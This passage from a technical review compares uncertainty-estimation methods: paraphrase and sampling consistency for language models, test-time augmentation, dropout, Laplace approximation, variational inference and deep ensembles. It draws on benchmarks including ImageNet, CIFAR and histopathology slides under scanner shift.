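|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.532 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.528 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.490 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.542 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
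| School statistics (MMLU) | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

Agreement predicted correctness well on the first four benchmarks but hardly at all on the statistics questions. Paraphrasing did slightly worse than repeated sampling in every comparison, which contradicts Cox and colleagues. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to paraphrases that change the question. The studies also used different models, and researchers rarely tune a rival method as much as their own.

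Oddly, a model that splits its answers evenly between two guesses, both with and without the added sentence, would count as perfectly consistent under the definition of C3. In samples of 30, though, the two splits will differ by chance, which lowers a guessing model's score and may account for some of the method's success.

The poor performance of stated confidence depends heavily on how the model is asked for it. Wang and Zhang tested four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, on three benchmarks with open answers. When a model reasoned and then stated one confidence, the average AUROC was 0.72. When it listed several candidate answers with probabilities that summed to 1, including a "None of the above" option, the AUROC was 0.77 from a single run. Averaging the stated confidences over five runs raised these figures to 0.81 and 0.83. Rewording the input therefore has to beat a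 strong baseline that takes little compute, much as the spread of predictions in image classifiers has to beat the top probability. Wang and Zhang evaluated 24 methods, including SPUQ, and none was consistently the best.

Extra runs can also worsen good calibration, as they do for image classifiers. GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time on CoQA, a conversational question-answering benchmark, and the ECE of its stated confidence was 0.010. Averaging over five runs raised the ECE to 0.108, probably because a few stray answers lowered confidence that had been about right.

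For models that answer questions about images, both the image and the question can be altered. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) alters the image in seven ways, and the question separately, to test whether uncertainty scores change. Some of its alterations darken the part of the image that holds the answer, so a useful score should rise, but nobody measured how many altered items remained valid. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning makes such models overconfident. The scores it evaluates include agreement across repeated samples, which doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

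### Changed questions, shared errors and cost

Paraphrases written by a language model can change a question's meaning. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the original question asks which part of the digestive system first changes food chemically, and the answer is saliva in the mouth. Mistral's longer paraphrase asks which organ starts the process "through enzyme secretion", which points towards two wrong options, "Enzymes in the stomach" and "Enzymes in the small intestine". If a model answers the paraphrase differently, that is weak evidence of its uncertainty on the original.

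Faghih and colleagues used a language model to check that each paraphrase asked for the same information as the original, and an inference model to check that each version followed from the other. Human annotators then judged 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs equivalent. Even if only 5% of paraphrases are faulty, a set of ten has a 40% chance of containing at least one. Faulty paraphrases may therefore explain some of GPT-4.1's 15% conflict rate on school mathematics. Because all 13 models received the same sets, they probably don't explain most of the smallest Qwen model's 48%.

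No filter helps when a model gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase, as image classifiers do across altered versions of some pictures. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions that models consistently answered wrongly, which suggests that many models share the same misconceptions. On SimpleQA, agreement across paraphrases had an ECE of 0.411, slightly worse than the 0.393 for repeated sampling.

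The amount of computation varies greatly between methods. SPUQ with five paraphrases takes one call to write them and six to answer. Wu and colleagues collected 60 answers to every question, and comparing these in pairs takes up to 1,770 judgements of whether two answers mean the same. Their experiments needed tens of millions of these judgements, which a small model made on two graphics processors. Models that reason at length multiply the computation needed for each answer, and Wu and colleagues tested ten additional models, including some of this kind, only on the statistics questions.

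## Comparison with dropout and ensembles, and what surveys conclude

Every method that measures disagreement requires extra runs of the model. The methods differ more in what they require before the first prediction. Some need access to the network's weights, and others need control over its training or storage for several versions of it.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the user needs | Extra training | Stored weights | Runs per prediction |
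|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time augmentation | Inputs and outputs | None | One set | One per copy |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A network with dropout layers and a way to keep them on | None, if the network trained with dropout | One set | One per random sample |
| Laplace approximation | The weights and the training data | None | One set, plus a description of the loss around it | One per random sample |
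| Variational inference | Control of the training | New or continued training | A mean and a variance for each weight | One per random sample |
| Deep ensemble | Control of the training | One full training run per member | One set per member | One per member |

Variational inference replaces each weight with a normal distribution and learns its mean and variance during training. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the weights of a trained network, based on how sharply the training loss curves there. Both then draw random weights for every run.

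All five methods can produce a prediction and a spread without labelled data beyond the training set. Fitting a temperature or setting a threshold that limits risk requires labelled validation data for every method. Learning a separate weight for each augmented copy also requires labels.

Dropout takes little effort only if the network already has dropout layers. When Ashukha and colleagues added them to a WideResNet, they trained it for 400 passes through the data instead of 300. In a VGG network, dropout layers beyond the first two made the predictions worse, even with dropout switched off at test time.

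Gawlikowski and colleagues describe several ways to shrink an ensemble. A sub-ensemble shares the early layers among all members and trains only the last part separately. A batch ensemble shares one weight matrix per layer and gives each member two short lists of numbers that rescale it. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the shared matrix has a million weights and each extra member adds 2,000 numbers. However, the members of a batch ensemble have to train together. Distillation trains one network to imitate the ensemble's average prediction, which avoids running every member but loses information about how much the members disagree.

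Test-time augmentation requires less training and storage than an ensemble, but it does not reduce computation at prediction time, since ten augmented copies of an input take as many runs as ten ensemble members. A fair comparison therefore uses the same number of runs for every method.

### The deep ensemble equivalent

Ashukha and colleagues compared methods this way on a very large scale. They trained 128 networks for each of four designs on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 1,024 networks in all, and another 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. With so many networks, they could ask how large a deep ensemble has to be to match a given method. They call the answer the deep ensemble equivalent (DEE). For a method $m$ with $k$ runs,

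$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k) = \min\{\, l \ge 1 : \mathrm{CLL}_{\mathrm{DE}}(l) \ge \mathrm{CLL}_m(k)\,\}$$

where $\mathrm{CLL}_{\mathrm{DE}}(l)$ is the average calibrated log-likelihood of an ensemble of $l$ networks. The score between two whole numbers comes from a straight line drawn between them. Suppose ensembles of two and three networks have calibrated log-likelihoods of −0.87 and −0.85. A method that reaches −0.86 then has a DEE of 2.5.

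The table gives the DEE of four methods. A snapshot ensemble saves the weights at several points during one long training run, and the training schedule pushes the network towards a new solution after each save.

| Method | WideResNet on CIFAR-100, 100 runs | ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 1.5 | not tested |
| Laplace approximation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Variational inference | 2.4 | 1.2 |
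| Snapshot ensemble | 20.0 | 4.2 |

A hundred dropout runs were equivalent to one and a half separately trained networks, and to only 1.1 on the VGG networks. Ashukha and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which has many low points. Networks trained from different starting points usually end up in different ones and make different mistakes, while dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation explore only the area around a single low point.

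Snapshot methods needed on average two to five times less training than deep ensembles to reach the same quality on the CIFAR datasets, but they could need up to 25 times as many forward passes per prediction. They therefore suit developers with little time for training and few images to classify.

The deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) measures the quality of the averaged prediction, not whether the spread of the individual predictions identifies errors. Because calibrated log-likelihood closely follows accuracy, a high DEE may largely reflect accuracy. The test images also came from the same source as the training images.

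### One network with many copies

Ashukha and colleagues tested adding test-time augmentation to the other methods. Each run received its own random crop of the picture, mirrored half the time, so augmentation required no extra runs. The table gives the negative calibrated log-likelihood on ImageNet, where lower is better. A single ResNet-50, run once on the centre of each picture, scores 0.938.

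| Runs | One network, augmented copies | Deep ensemble, plain pictures | Deep ensemble, augmented copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.823 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.851 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| 50 | 0.805 | 0.788 | 0.739 |

A single network run on 50 augmented copies of each input gained 89% as much as an ensemble of 50 networks, but with five copies it gained only a third as much as an ensemble of five. Ashukha and colleagues describe one augmented network as performing close to an ensemble of the same size, which is fair at 50 runs but overstated at 5. The gap narrows because the ensemble barely improves after ten members, while additional copies still help the single network.

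They did not publish a DEE for the augmented network, but it can be estimated from their other scores. Five copies are equivalent to about one and a half networks, ten copies to about three, and fifty copies to ten. A developer who replaces ten networks with one network and fifty copies trains nine fewer networks but does five times as much computing for every picture. This makes sense for a hospital that reads a few hundred scans a day, but not for a service that sorts millions of photographs.

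On ImageNet, combining augmented copies with randomly sampled weights added nothing. With 50 runs, variational inference with copies scored 0.805 and the Laplace approximation 0.809, compared with 0.805 for the ordinary network with copies. Wang and colleagues had found the same with dropout on brain scans. Adding copies to an ensemble helped once it had at least ten members. With five, the ensemble did better on unaugmented images, probably because five random crops too often miss part of the object.

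On the small CIFAR images, augmented copies still helped single networks but did little for strong ensembles. With 100 runs on CIFAR-100, they cut a single ResNet-110's error from 22.66% to 20.98%, but the ensemble's error only from 16.97% to 16.74%. The VGG ensemble's error rose slightly, from 19.88% to 20.23%. Ashukha and colleagues suggest that 32 × 32 pixel images leave little room for varied crops.

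Augmented copies also worsened the calibration of the ImageNet ensembles. Accuracy rose, but the log-likelihood without temperature scaling fell, so a user who skipped the scaling would have concluded that augmentation hurt. Ashukha and colleagues attribute this to the size of the crops. The standard random crop for ImageNet can keep as little as 8% of the image, and the network's predictions on such small fragments have low confidence. An ensemble's average is already less confident than its members, and the fragments lower its confidence further. Milder crops avoided the problem. With a refitted temperature, however, severe crops could give the better final result, so the best crop depends on whether the user plans to calibrate.

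### Tissue slides from other hospitals

*Benchmarking Common Uncertainty Estimation Methods with Histopathological Images under Domain Shift* (Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues, 2023) compares the methods on images from new sources. It uses 50 slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals, which between them used three kinds of scanner. A ResNet-34 classified small tiles cut from the slides by whether they contained tumour.

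The study tested two kinds of distribution shift. In the weak shift, the test hospitals were new but used a scanner already present in the training data. In the strong shift, the scanners were new as well. The ensembles had five members, while dropout, variational inference and test-time augmentation each used ten runs, twice as many predictions. Test-time augmentation used the same random crops, quarter turns and small colour changes as training.

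The table shows the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which averages accuracy over every possible share of rejected tiles, so higher is better. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on tumour and healthy tiles. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Method | Weak shift, familiar hospitals | Weak shift, new hospitals | Strong shift, familiar hospitals | Strong shift, new hospitals |
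|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, one run | 0.911 | 0.938 | 0.906 | 0.940 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.917 | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.964 |
| Dropout | 0.912 | 0.947 | 0.886 | 0.961 |
| Augmented copies | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.961 |
| Ensemble with copies | 0.905 | 0.928 | 0.933 | 0.955 |

Augmented copies had their clearest advantage at the familiar hospitals of the strong-shift experiment, where they beat the single run by about 2.6 points and dropout scored below it. At the new hospitals of the weak-shift experiment, they were slightly worse than a single run. Most of the other gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs. Some slides from the new hospitals contained unusually large tumours, which fill whole tiles and are easy to recognise, so the higher scores there don't mean that the shift made the task easier.

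Augmentation looks worse when judged by the shape of the curves than by the areas under them. Its curves were the only ones that did not rise steadily as Mehrtens and colleagues rejected more tiles, and at new hospitals accuracy stopped improving once they had rejected about half. A likely cause is that on some tiles the model gives every augmented copy the same confident wrong answer, so no uncertainty threshold removes those tiles.

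Without rejection, the ensemble was the only basic method that improved balanced accuracy on the new scanners. It reached 79.4%, compared with 74.0% for a single network, 73.5% for dropout and 73.2% for test-time augmentation. Under the weak shift, none of these methods improved on the single network's 69.6%.

On the new scanners, test-time augmentation had the worst calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.058 against 0.038 for one plain run. Hekler and colleagues, however, found that averaging over augmented copies lowered the ECE on skin photographs and corrupted CIFAR images. The tissue network may already have been underconfident on these slides, which would explain the difference, but the ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. For the weak shift, Mehrtens and colleagues write that the single network and its ensemble were best calibrated, but their own figures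 put test-time augmentation marginally ahead, at 0.030 against 0.032 and 0.031, and these differences are too small to rank the methods.

They also compared ranking the tiles by the confidence of the averaged prediction with ranking them by the variance across the runs. In 21 comparisons, covering seven methods and three groups of test hospitals, variance tied twice and lost 19 times. For augmented copies, ranking by variance instead of confidence lowered the area from 0.932 to 0.926 at the familiar hospitals and from 0.897 to 0.877 at one of the new ones. Each difference is small, but together they support a suspicion from the work on error detection that most of the benefit comes from the averaged prediction and little from the disagreement between runs.

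### Wrong labels in the training data

Pathologists often disagree about where a tumour ends, so Mehrtens and colleagues also trained on labels they had deliberately made worse and tested against the original labels. The table gives balanced accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

| Training labels | One network | Ensemble of five | Dropout | Augmented copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
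| Original | 82.9% | 84.7% | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| Tiles barely touching a tumour included | 83.2% | 83.0% | 80.6% | 86.0% |
| A quarter of border tiles flipped | 78.8% | 78.8% | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| A quarter of all tiles flipped | 83.8% | 83.3% | 80.7% | 82.9% |

Augmented copies came first in three of the four rows, and their lead in the first row shows that much of their advantage was unrelated to bad labels. With random flips everywhere, the single network did best, which conflicts with the paper's statement that augmentation beat all other methods by a large margin.

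Randomly flipping training labels also raised the ECE of every method from about 0.02 to between 0.26 and 0.28. This is expected, because a network trained with a quarter of its labels wrong learns to be at most about 75% confident, while about 95% of its predictions matched the clean test labels. Averaging can't fix this underconfidence, but fitting a temperature on correctly labelled tiles probably would.

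Mehrtens and colleagues left out each of the five hospitals in turn and compared eight methods on the missing hospital. Test-time augmentation ranked anywhere from first to eighth for balanced accuracy, and from second to eighth for the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. They do not recommend a single best method, but they mildly prefer ensembles, because an ensemble using any given method usually did better than one network using the same method.

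### Augmentation against dropout

In other experiments, neither test-time augmentation nor dropout was consistently better. Augmentation was clearly better at outlining brains and tumours, and at finding misclassified pixels in retinal vessel segmentation. Dropout was better at spotting unreadable heart recordings, and at ranking errors on CIFAR-100 in the mixup experiments of Lee and colleagues.

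Comparisons between test-time augmentation and dropout depend heavily on the settings each team picks. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 in the last layer and dropout at 0.3 after every block are practically two different methods, as are augmentation with a mirror flip and augmentation with a severe crop. A comparison that tests one setting of each method shows only which of those two settings did better.

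Comparisons with ensembles give more consistent results. Test-time augmentation comes close to an ensemble on images like the training data if it uses enough augmented copies. *ValUES* also found that the spread of predictions across copies was about as good as the spread across five networks at detecting unfamiliar spheres and street scenes. On tissue images from new scanners, though, only the ensemble made the predictions more accurate.

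### What the surveys say

Gawlikowski and colleagues discuss test-time augmentation much more briefly than Bayesian networks and ensembles. They call the method easy because it leaves the model unchanged, needs no additional data, and can be implemented with standard libraries. Their main condition is that the augmentations be valid, meaning they shouldn't produce inputs outside the target distribution.

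The survey attributes the popularity of test-time augmentation in medical imaging to habit and cost. Scans are expensive to collect, so medical teams already augment heavily during training and can reuse the same alterations at test time. The survey also warns that any score based on disagreement, including those from ensembles and Bayesian networks, fails when all the predictions favour the same wrong class.

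Ziaee and Ovens (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation*, reviewed work published mainly between 2021 and February 2025. They rate test-time augmentation's uncertainty estimates as moderate in quality and variable in calibration, and they rate deep ensembles higher on both. They recommend test-time augmentation when the user can't retrain or modify the model and when clinically valid transformations exist.

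These ratings rest on few studies. Of the 80 studies that Ziaee and Ovens list, three use test-time augmentation alone and three more combine it with other methods, while at least 16 use dropout alone. The counts are approximate because Ziaee and Ovens list a placenta study under dropout but describe it as augmentation in the text.

Even the three standalone studies are unusual. One projects brain scans onto a sphere. The other two use the Segment Anything Model, a large general-purpose network that outlines whatever object a user marks with a box or a point, and they vary the box instead of the picture. If slightly different boxes around the same tumour produce very different outlines, the doctor has reason to doubt all of them. Ziaee and Ovens call this prompt-induced uncertainty, and it matters in clinics because different users draw different boxes. The list therefore appears to contain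 no study of ordinary flips and rotations used alone, so its ratings provide little information about them.

Ziaee and Ovens state that their ratings summarise commonly reported characteristics and are not universal rankings. Their review is narrative and has no records of how they screened studies. They consider the studies' numbers impossible to compare directly because datasets, network designs and metrics differ.

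Both surveys agree that augmentation is simple, works with any model, takes more computation with every copy, and depends on the choice of transformations for its value. The segmentation survey classifies augmentation mainly as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, as does the review of probabilistic segmentation by Valiuddin and colleagues. Elsewhere it describes the spread as sensitivity to the chosen transformations, which fits the evidence better. The experiments in *ValUES* went against the aleatoric label, and repeating the label in a survey doesn't add evidence for it.

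### Open questions and later answers

Gawlikowski and colleagues left open which augmentations capture uncertainty. They guessed that a simple reflection might capture little, and that stretching or shearing suited to the field might capture more. Later work supports this guess for whole datasets. Ng and colleagues found that agreement under strong distortions predicted the accuracy of image classifiers much better than agreement under flips and crops. For single predictions, the choice of augmentation also depends on the network. Bahat and Shakhnarovich found that a mirror image is less informative about a network trained on mirrored images.

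The number of augmented copies needed depends on what is being estimated. Experiments on brain scans and ImageNet suggest that the averaged prediction needs tens of copies, though the exact number varies by task. One copy per input can be enough to predict a model's accuracy on a whole dataset. It is still unclear how many copies are needed to estimate the spread of predictions for one patient, since most experiments have measured something else.

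Later experiments confirmed the warning about shared mistakes. In Kalita and Singh's tests, the share of augmented copies that kept the same predicted label was much worse at detecting images from outside the training classes than the top probability from a single run.

*ValUES* offered a shared test framework for segmentation in 2024, but Ziaee and Ovens still list the lack of standard benchmarks among the main obstacles. They ask future studies to report at least one calibration measure, one measure of how well uncertainty ranks or detects errors, and one spatial or visual check. Many comparisons between augmentation, dropout and ensembles, including the plots of Wang and colleagues, would not meet these requirements.
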